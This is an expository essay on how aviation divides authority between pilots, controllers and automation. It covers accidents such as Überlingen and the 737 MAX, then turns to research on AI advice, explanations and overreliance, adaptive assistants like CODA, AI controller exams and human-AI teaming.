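On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, and if two are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

According to the 2004 report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, a single controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had degraded his radar and telephone systems. He noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began that instruction, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. Both aircraft descended because the 757's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller,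 who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised.

The Tupolev's crew had some basis for their choice. Their operations manual described TCAS as an additional aid and listed correct execution of the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The BFU found that the international rules and the instructions from manufacturers and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Both crews had the authority to decide, but neither knew what the other would do. TCAS advice works only if both crews follow it, or at least neither does the opposite, so leaving the choice to each captain was dangerous.

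In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to that advice. They normally still fly the manoeuvre themselves, although Airbus later introduced an autopilot that can do it. The rule removes the captain's ordinary discretion to prefer the controller's judgement. This is a small departure from Billings's conclusion, but it fits his requirement that each part of the system know the others' intentions.

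### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the wings met the air at a steep angle. The system used the reading from only one of the two sensors that measured this angle, and on both flights that reading was false.

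The pilots could stop MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds after they let go. To stop it completely, they had to cut the power to the motor that moves the horizontal tail. Boeing had not described MCAS in the crews' manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS.

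In 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its report on the Lion Air accident, and the NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The table compares those assumptions with what happened.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would notice the unwanted movement and correct it within a few seconds | The Lion Air captain corrected it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small |
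| If it continued, they would cut the power to the trim motor | The Lion Air crew never did. The Ethiopian crew did, but could not turn the manual trim wheel at high speed, and restored the power |
| Simulator tests could present the trim movement by itself | The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree |

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The response time assumed in federal guidance was about four seconds. Even a well-prepared pilot could therefore be much slower than was assumed in the safety assessment.

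Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the trim motor and completed the flight. But even with a third pilot in the cockpit, they took several minutes to cut the power. One success doesn't establish that nearly every crew would manage it, as a system with this much authority required.

Billings's principle, read only as a demand for an off switch, would not have prevented these accidents, because the aircraft had one. Boeing failed to meet his requirements that pilots be informed about the automation and able to predict its behavior. The redesigned system, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares readings from both sensors and acts only once for each event. Its movements are also small enough for pilots to counter with the control column alone.

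### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, has authority over the fighter. A pilot can concentrate so much on a target that they fly into the ground, or pass out during a hard turn and be unable to respond to a warning or overrule the system.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It acts only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Its designers ranked three requirements, from highest priority to lowest: do no harm, don't interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Pilots can override it. By 2019 its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with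 saving eight pilots in seven incidents. In one, shown in a video released in 2016, a student passed out in a turn and the aircraft recovered by itself as his instructor shouted at him over the radio to pull up.

The count of saves comes from the manufacturer, and each one depends on a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is easy to accept for an unconscious student and harder to accept for a pilot who was already starting to recover. But even a few genuine saves are strong evidence against the claim that a machine should never act without human approval.

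Auto GCAS and MCAS both move the aircraft without asking the pilot, so their levels of automation don't explain their different results. Auto GCAS makes one short manoeuvre and then returns control, and pilots know it is there and want it to work. MCAS could act repeatedly on a single false reading without its pilots knowing what it was. The case for this kind of authority is also weaker in airliners, because two pilots are unlikely to pass out together and a sudden 5 g pull-up would injure passengers.

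### Limits that pilots can and can't push through

Airliner manufacturers have disagreed for decades about how firmly envelope protection, the use of computers to keep an aircraft within safe limits, should restrict pilots. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320's pilot can't bank beyond 67 degrees or load the structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far they move the sidestick. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Its controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge of safe flight, but the pilot can exceed the limits by applying more force.

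A hard limit helps when a pilot has to react at once. If a crew is about to hit a mountain, they can pull the stick fully back, and the computer will get nearly all the available lift from the wings without letting the aircraft stall. A pilot with soft limits has to judge how far to pull while frightened. The NTSB found that this protection let the captain of the A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 pull fully back without stalling, although the same system reduced the effect of his last nose-up commands.

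Defenders of soft limits can cite the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice what an A320's computer would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft safely, though a gentler recovery might also have worked. Designers who set a hard limit also assume that they have foreseen every situation in which exceeding it might be better. Billings doubted that designers could have such foresight.

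Hard limits are only as reliable as the data they use. In 2008, false sensor data led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The captain said that pulling back seemed to have no effect at first. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeed data were unreliable and dropped the stall protection when the crew most needed it. Designers have to choose between keeping a limit that may rely on bad data and removing it from a crew who may be used to having it.

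Regulators have also disagreed about whether pilots should be able to overpower an autopilot. Learmount wrote in FlightGlobal that European certifiers treated the automatic go-around, in which the autopilot abandons a landing and climbs away, as an emergency measure for landings in very poor visibility. They wanted pilots to be able to stop it only by deliberately disconnecting the autopilot. The FAA had approved aircraft on which pilots could also override it by applying force to the controls.

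In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya when the first officer accidentally selected go-around. The crew tried to push the nose down while the autopilot moved the horizontal tail to raise it. The aircraft pitched up and stalled, and 264 people died. Learmount concluded that the accident probably would not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot first pushed against it. Europe's joint regulators dropped their requirement in March 1996. A pilot who pushes hard against the controls nearly always means to, so ignoring that push was a mistake even if the pilot had caused the problem.

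### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the nearest human protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes Three Mile Island and Air France 447 among its examples, and argues that public accounts of both concentrated on operators' errors and paid less attention to how the system had contributed to them.

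The Tempe crash fits this pattern in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and only the operator was convicted.

Calling the Uber operator a moral crumple zone draws attention to the company's failures, but it may also excuse her choice to look at her phone when she could have watched the road. The term is most useful when someone establishes how much control the person had, which requires evidence about what they could see, how long they had to respond and what other operators did in the same position.

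Elish's cases don't show how often blame falls on the nearest operator. Managers and manufacturers are sometimes blamed too. A Swiss court convicted four employees of the Zurich control company over Überlingen in 2007, three of them managers. Some early commentary on the 737 MAX accidents blamed the pilots, but Boeing later paid large settlements and replaced its chief executive. These cases suggest that thorough investigations can reduce the risk Elish described.

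Another objection is that someone has to answer for each flight, and dividing responsibility among hundreds of engineers and managers may leave nobody feeling obliged to act. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austria's air traffic control agency told CANSO, the trade body for such agencies, that automation should never take accountability away from operators or supervisors. Elish worries that automation will leave them accountable while taking away their control. Companies can address both concerns by keeping a person in charge and holding them responsible only for what they could have noticed and changed in time.

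### Passing tasks between controllers and automation

Most of these cases concern emergencies, but authority can also pass back and forth during ordinary work. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir, Hurter and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant called CODA that takes over routine tasks when a controller is likely to become too busy. The team built a working research interface and refined it in three workshops, but did not measure its effect on performance.

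CODA has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto. Two columns on the screen show which tasks belong to the controller and which to CODA, and a task moves to the other column when its owner changes.

CODA can't take on any task that keeps aircraft apart. It may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but the controller handles any speed change meant for separation. It also leaves alone any flight in a suspected conflict. Controllers in the workshops insisted that the type of task doesn't determine whether it is critical. For example, managing one aircraft in a holding pattern may be routine, but managing several may not be.

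CODA chooses its mode based on the traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as brain activity. It rates the current and near-future level of each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), then takes a weighted average of the two ratings. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and will soon be high scores 2.5. CODA uses the highest of the three scores and moves up a mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back down is lower, to avoid rapid switching between modes.

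CODA can enter Proactive-Strong mode only with a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, and it leaves that mode if the estimate becomes unreliable. This limits what CODA can do on poor information. But if a sensor came loose during a traffic peak, CODA could hand decisions back to a controller who is already overloaded.

The veto is also weak because CODA enters Proactive-Strong when demand is high and the controller has the least time to read a notification and object. The prototype allowed five seconds. Controllers in the last workshop called this "much too short" and said that ten would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before CODA started it, and to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead. They did not want more explanation, because they had no time to check the assistant.

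Veyrié and colleagues turned these comments into requirements for a longer or adjustable veto period and a clear point after which CODA's action can't be undone. After that point, the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures. The requirements come from only eight experienced controllers, all instructors at one French school, and only two of them attended the last of the three workshops. Their objection to five seconds is still convincing, since a single exchange with a pilot can last that long.

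A companion study tested CODA in simulated traffic in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that four controllers used a version that assigned whole flights to an AI assistant, either with their approval or automatically, in which case they could take the flights back. Vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic. These results are preliminary because only four controllers took part.

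Mental workload did not change significantly, although reducing it at busy moments was one of CODA's main purposes. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to controllers feeling they still had to monitor the flights that the AI was handling. Practice may reduce the effect of learning the system, but the need to monitor will probably remain for as long as controllers are accountable for what the assistant does.

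## AI advice and explanations for pilots and controllers

An AI-based system can help operators decide without taking any authority from them. Suppose a power cut closes the airport an airliner is heading for. The system could help the crew in three ways:

- **Recommendation.** The system names another airport, and the crew accept or reject it.
- **Process support.** The system organises information while the crew reason. It lists nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance, and marks possible problems, but the crew work out the answer.
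- **Explanation.** The system gives reasons for its recommendation, for example that the airport has a long runway and the aircraft would arrive with plenty of fuel.

The crew make the decision in every case, so AI advice is useful only if it improves their decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards. Augmentation means the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy, which other researchers call complementary performance or complementarity, means they do better together than either does alone.

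Augmentation is a reasonable aim where law or safety requires a person, as in an airliner. But if a crew with AI advice does worse than the AI would have done alone, the crew is overruling good advice more often than correcting bad advice.

### When two do better than one

Suppose a controller and an AI each judge whether two aircraft will come too close. The controller is right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average:

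- both are right in 76.5 (0.85 × 0.90)
- only the AI is right in 13.5 (0.15 × 0.90)
- only the controller is right in 8.5 (0.85 × 0.10)
- both are wrong in 1.5 (0.15 × 0.10)

The controller and the AI are both right in 76.5 per cent of cases, and exactly one of them is right in another 22 per cent. If the controller makes the final decision and picks the right side in a share s of those cases, the pair's accuracy is 0.765 + 0.22s. This is higher than the AI's 90 per cent only if s is more than 0.135 / 0.22, or about 61 per cent. A controller who tossed a coin at every disagreement would bring the pair to 87.5 per cent, which is better than the controller alone but worse than the AI. Always picking the right side would bring it to 98.5 per cent.

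Errors are often not independent, for example when a controller and a tool both use the same faulty flight plan. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for how often both are wrong. If h is the person's error rate, m the machine's, and ρ the correlation between their errors:

share of cases where both are wrong = hm + ρ√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)]

The table applies it to the same controller and AI.

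| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Right picks needed to beat the AI | Pair's accuracy with 75% right picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 22.0% | 61% | 93.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 15.6% | 66% | 91.4% |
| 0.6 | 7.9% | 9.1% | 77% | 89.8% |
| 0.79 | 10.0% | 5.0% | Impossible | 88.8% |

When the controller and the AI tend to make the same errors, the controller has fewer chances to correct the AI, and the AI is right in a larger share of their disagreements. If a controller resolves three in four disagreements correctly, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's when their errors are independent, but less accurate when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At a correlation of about 0.79, the highest possible with these error rates, the controller is wrong every time the AI is.

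The calculation assumes that the final answer is one of the two original answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that when there are several options, the person and the AI may choose one that neither first proposed. A crew discussing a diversion might do this, and so could sometimes exceed the limits in the table.

When a person and an AI disagree, the AI's confidence can help the person judge which of them is right, as long as the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were all right 66 per cent of the time. People using an AI were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Two equally accurate tools can therefore differ in how much they help.

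### What experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, with 370 comparisons, and expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

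The results varied widely. The combination of person and AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but would have scored 73 per cent by accepting all its answers.

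If errors were independent, the earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how often people chose the right side when only one side was right. The figure was about 86 per cent for the bird task, where 61 per cent would have been enough, and about 60 per cent for hotel reviews, where 69 per cent was needed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

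These experiments cover AI only up to mid-2023, and most did not involve generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The main finding of 2024 therefore seems to hold for newer systems.

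The newer numbers warrant some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 of the papers at each stage. The experiments that measured AI alone may also differ from the much larger number that did not.

Both reviews suggest that people and AI might do better by splitting a task than by both attempting all of it. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance, too few to test this. In the 2026 data, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both standards, but they may also have differed in other ways, so splitting the task may not have been the cause.

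Some human-AI teams do better than either the person or the AI would without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a conventional planning algorithm, a language model, or both. People given both scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of two alternatives: people using only the algorithm, and the language model using the algorithm without a person. Ordering stock is very different from flying, but the result shows that adding a person does not always worsen a capable AI's performance.

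### Pilots choosing where to divert

The averages cover students and people recruited online as well as professionals, so they are a weak guide to how pilots will use AI advice. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers. Each pilot made three diversion decisions in a simulated Airbus A320, using a tablet that listed nearby airports with the runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

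Eight pilots had only this list. Another eight also received up to three recommended airports when something went wrong. A third group had "continuous support", which marked possible problems at surrounding airports throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The last group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The third flight tested whether pilots would notice a flaw in the AI's advice. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the AI recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, but the AI did not take traffic into account. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

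| Help | Pilots who fell into the trap |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain list was statistically significant. The study is reasonable evidence that recommendations led pilots to overlook traffic, which fits the steep loss Onnasch's team found once automation helps choose an action. It doesn't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations, because with eight pilots in each group, a difference between six and four could easily arise by chance.

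Continuous support also biased pilots' decisions through what its designers chose to highlight. It marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were acceptable. Pilots who saw the same information without colour barely mentioned it.

Recommendations did not always save time. After an engine failure on the first flight, pilots in all three AI groups decided 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with only the list, although the smallest of these differences could have been due to chance. When a passenger had a heart attack on the second flight, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with only the list.

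Pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of those with both had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

The experiment differed from airline flying in ways that could affect the result. Each pilot worked alone, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic. The AI was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, and a learned system might make less regular errors. The trap also came after two flights on which nearly every pilot chose the AI's top recommendation. That probably made them more trusting, but daily use of a tool would build trust in the same way.

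### Why an explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer

Yellow and red marks explained the recommendations in this experiment by showing which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could change the criteria. The researchers had also told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. An explanation built only from the factors the AI considered doesn't reveal a factor the designers left out, so it can be accurate even when the recommendation is wrong.

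Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right. In signal detection terms, the explanation lowers a person's criterion for accepting the advice without improving their sensitivity to errors. The next table uses the earlier example of a controller who is right 85 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, and the acceptance rates are made up.

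| Explanation | Accepts the AI when only the AI is right | Accepts the AI when only the controller is right | Pair right, per 100 cases | AI errors corrected, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 89.5 | 0.9 |
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 92.9 | 4.3 |

The persuasive explanation improves the average by one case in 100, but the controller now corrects only a third as many of the AI's errors. This would look like a success in an experiment that reported only the average. It could be a serious loss in air traffic control, where a person checks the advice in order to make those corrections.

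Some experiments suggest that ordinary explanations often persuade people without helping them judge whether the AI is right. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a small 2019 study of a system that gave dietary advice, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as real ones. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining what the explanation says.

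Displays that give operators information they can check have had better results. In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues had 30 people choose between plans that an agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. The agent sometimes recommended the worse plan. People chose better when the display also showed the agent's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty, and their workload did not increase. In 2024 Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on such transparency and found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, also without extra workload.

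Evidence from pilots also supports displaying an aid's confidence. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots an imperfect aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Compared with pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, those who saw a continuously updated estimate of its confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. But Zhang and colleagues note that AI models can be wrong with high confidence.

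The broader evidence is less encouraging. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. Either kind of explanation in the table could produce that result, since both improve on the controller's unaided 85 per cent.

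Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that the average may be weak because participants had little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

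People who had an AI's explanations but no feedback performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.31. Those who also had feedback performed better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. The reason may be that people have to see an AI succeed and fail before they can tell which of its explanations go with wrong answers. But none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so Berger and colleagues describe the result as correlational.

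Pilots and controllers often get poor feedback on whether advice was good. If a controller accepts a recommended turn and the aircraft stay apart, nobody learns whether they would have stayed apart without it. A crew that diverts to one airport doesn't find out how the landing would have gone at another. Simulator training could provide this feedback, because an instructor can replay the same traffic with the advice the controller rejected.

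Explanations also take time to read, so the controllers who tried CODA did not want more of them. In Zhang's interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation, and only four asked how it weighted its criteria.

These requests suggest that explanations should aim to make the AI's advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made it much easier to verify the AI's answer. A controller can check a proposed turn at a glance if the conflict tool draws both aircraft's predicted paths after the turn, but not if it only describes how it ranked the possible turns.

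Designers can also get people to think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with measures such as asking people to decide first, but participants disliked these measures. Zhang and colleagues add that such measures leave people without support while they make their own decision. Process support might avoid this problem because it helps the crew throughout and can show the recommendation last. Several pilots in Zhang's study suggested this order, and one compared it to a captain who lets the first officer speak first.

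### Examining an AI controller

Researchers need to know how well an AI does alone to tell whether it and a controller do better together, but they have usually tested AI controllers on tasks much simpler than real traffic. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) instead gave two AI agents the practical exam from a basic NATS course for trainee controllers. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, ran the project with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

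Human trainees spend five months on the course and practise on about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector. The agents could practise on copies of these exercises, but the researchers hid the exam exercises from them. Each agent then controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor read the reports and judged the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers did not assess radio communication or human factors, which human trainees must also pass.

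Neither agent used machine learning. Hawk followed rules the team drew from interviews with controllers and training materials. Falcon used an optimisation algorithm to search for an efficient set of paths.

The table shows where the assessor judged each agent satisfactory. The team revised Hawk's rules between its two attempts.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
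|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assessor recorded no case in which Falcon let aircraft get too close. Hawk also kept aircraft apart, but it gave one unsafe clearance and failed six times to ensure separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving clearances that keep aircraft apart without further instructions, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. An agent that only predicts that two aircraft will miss each other doesn't meet that standard. A test that counted only losses of separation would not have detected Hawk's failures.

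The same standard would matter if an agent worked with a controller. A clearance that stays safe without further action gives the controller time to notice a mistake, without requiring someone to be watching at the right moment to make a later correction.

Familiar techniques may also be easier to check. Hawk did better than Falcon on controlling partly because its methods resembled those instructors teach, while Falcon tended to use highly optimised paths. A controller can probably judge a standard manoeuvre faster than an unusual one, even if the unusual one saves fuel. Carvell and colleagues did not test this, because no controller worked with either agent.

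The grades depend on instructors' judgement, so the researchers had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The instructors agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.59 between their scores, and they agreed about as well on agents as on people. This makes the assessment useful, but a single instructor's score is not enough to settle a close case. The exam also covers only the basics, so an agent that passed it would still be far from ready to control real traffic.

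### Cockpit assistants and language models

In an emergency, pilots may have to search through checklists and manuals to find out what has gone wrong. Stanford University and the US Air Force have tested an assistant that searches these documents for them. Stanford Report (2026) compares it to a highly advanced "Ctrl + F". The assistant runs on an iPad and, according to FlightGlobal, can return guidance within seconds.

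According to Edwards Air Force Base, twenty-four students at the Air Force's test pilot school each flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with an AI assistant and one without. The researchers wanted to measure how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of ambiguous faults. They used a simulator at Stanford for failures too dangerous to try in the air. In early 2026 they were still analysing the flight results, so the trial is evidence that pilots can use such a tool in flight, but not yet that it helps them.

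The results are easier to interpret if the researchers varied the order of the flights and which scenario came with the assistant. Otherwise, pilots might have done better on the second flight because they had practised, or because the fault in that flight was easier to handle. It would also help to know what pilots did when the assistant found the wrong procedure.

A fast answer saves little time if checking it is slow. Suppose a crew needs 240 seconds to find a procedure by hand. An assistant answers in 5 seconds, the crew take 60 seconds to check the answer, and one answer in 20 is wrong, after which they search by hand. The average time is:

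5 + 60 + (0.05 × 240) = 77 seconds

An assistant that answered in 1 second instead of 5 would reduce the total time from 77 seconds to 73. If it still took 5 seconds but opened the manual at the right page, so that checking took 20 seconds, the total would fall to 37. A crew that skipped the check would need only 5 seconds, but would follow the wrong procedure one time in 20. Faster answers make checking a larger share of the total time, which may tempt crews to skip it.

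The fluency of language models may add to this temptation. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was.

Those participants were answering test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how pilots would treat an answer that conflicted with their instruments. A pilot has other evidence and much more at stake, but the pilots who shut down an engine after a single false fire message also had other evidence.

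Interest in language models for aviation has grown quickly. In *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 studies and found that 28 per cent of those published in 2024 were about language models. Only some of the studies bear on advice in the cockpit, because others cover uses such as analysing accident reports and detecting pilots' workload.

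*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models in the role of the monitoring pilot. The model receives instructions from the flying pilot, checks the state of a simulated cockpit and operates its systems during emergency procedures, while the flying pilot controls the aircraft's path. The benchmark's main score counts a task as a success only if the model reaches the goal without breaking a safety constraint from the aircraft's handbook. This is better than scoring only the final state, because a model could restart an engine but do something dangerous in the process.

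Such a benchmark tests the model without a real crew, so it can't show whether pilots would catch the model's errors. But researchers can rerun it whenever a developer releases a new model, while recruiting and testing 32 pilots takes months. Developers have already replaced the models used in many of the human experiments, including ChatGPT-4o, which the doctors in the Pakistan trial used, and GPT-3.5, one of the models Steyvers's team used.

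The error rates in those experiments are therefore out of date, and newer models may make different kinds of errors. The arithmetic of combining two judgements still applies, and a better model makes the person's job harder. If the AI in the first example were right 97 per cent of the time, the controller would have to choose correctly in about 85 per cent of the cases where only one of them was right, up from 61 per cent, to match the AI alone. Choosing correctly every time would add only about 2.6 correct decisions per 100 cases to the AI's total. Those few cases could include a preventable collision, but the controller would have to find them among far more cases in which the AI was right and the controller was wrong.

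## Human-AI teaming and smaller crews

Some researchers and manufacturers want AI-based systems to act more like colleagues. In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI-based system share goals and adjust to each other's work. By this definition, a simple conflict detector is a tool, because the controller has to do all the adjusting.

The designer of a tool works mainly on its output, while the designer of a teammate also has to plan how it will coordinate with the people around it. The distinction could also affect staffing, because airlines would have a case for flying with one pilot if an AI-based system could do everything a first officer does for a captain.

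### What a team player has to do

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people need in order to work together. They named four requirements:

- **A basic compact.** The parties agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals. Anyone who is dropping out has to signal it to the others.
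- **Mutual predictability.** Each can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan around it.
- **Mutual directability.** Each can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- **Common ground.** They share the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the work depends on, and repair them when they drift apart.

Displaying information where everyone can see it isn't enough to establish common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff officer to make sure the officer had seen it, because the display couldn't show who had noticed the event.

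The table applies the four requirements to three machines and a person.

| | Conflict detector | Autopilot | Language-model assistant | Human first officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic compact | None. It may display a fault message | None. It warns when it disconnects, but may compensate silently until then | It can produce a promise, but nothing holds it to the promise | Yes, and will usually speak up when overloaded |
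| Predictability | Controllers learn when it alerts. It predicts aircraft, not controllers | Good in familiar modes, poor in rare ones. It doesn't predict the pilot | The same request can bring different answers. It can infer some of the user's aims | Good, through training and standard procedures, and in both directions |
| Directability | Through its settings only | Very good, but in one direction | Takes plain-language instructions, and may misapply them | Takes orders from the captain and can challenge them |
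| Common ground | Shows its data, but has no record of what the controller has noticed | Shows its modes and targets, with the same gap | Limited to what people type and what sensors supply | Shares the briefing and the view, and can ask what the captain has seen |

None of the three machines meets all four requirements. The autopilot does best on taking direction, which people also expect of a good tool. The first officer differs most from the machines in noticing that the captain has missed something and saying so. A cockpit warning system does a little of this, but only for events its designers listed.

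Language models have narrowed some of these gaps. Klein and colleagues wrote that no existing or upcoming automation could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. An assistant can now ask what the crew are trying to achieve and restate the plan. But "understood" is weaker evidence of common ground when it comes from an assistant than from a first officer, because the first officer has trained on the same aircraft and can look out of the same window.

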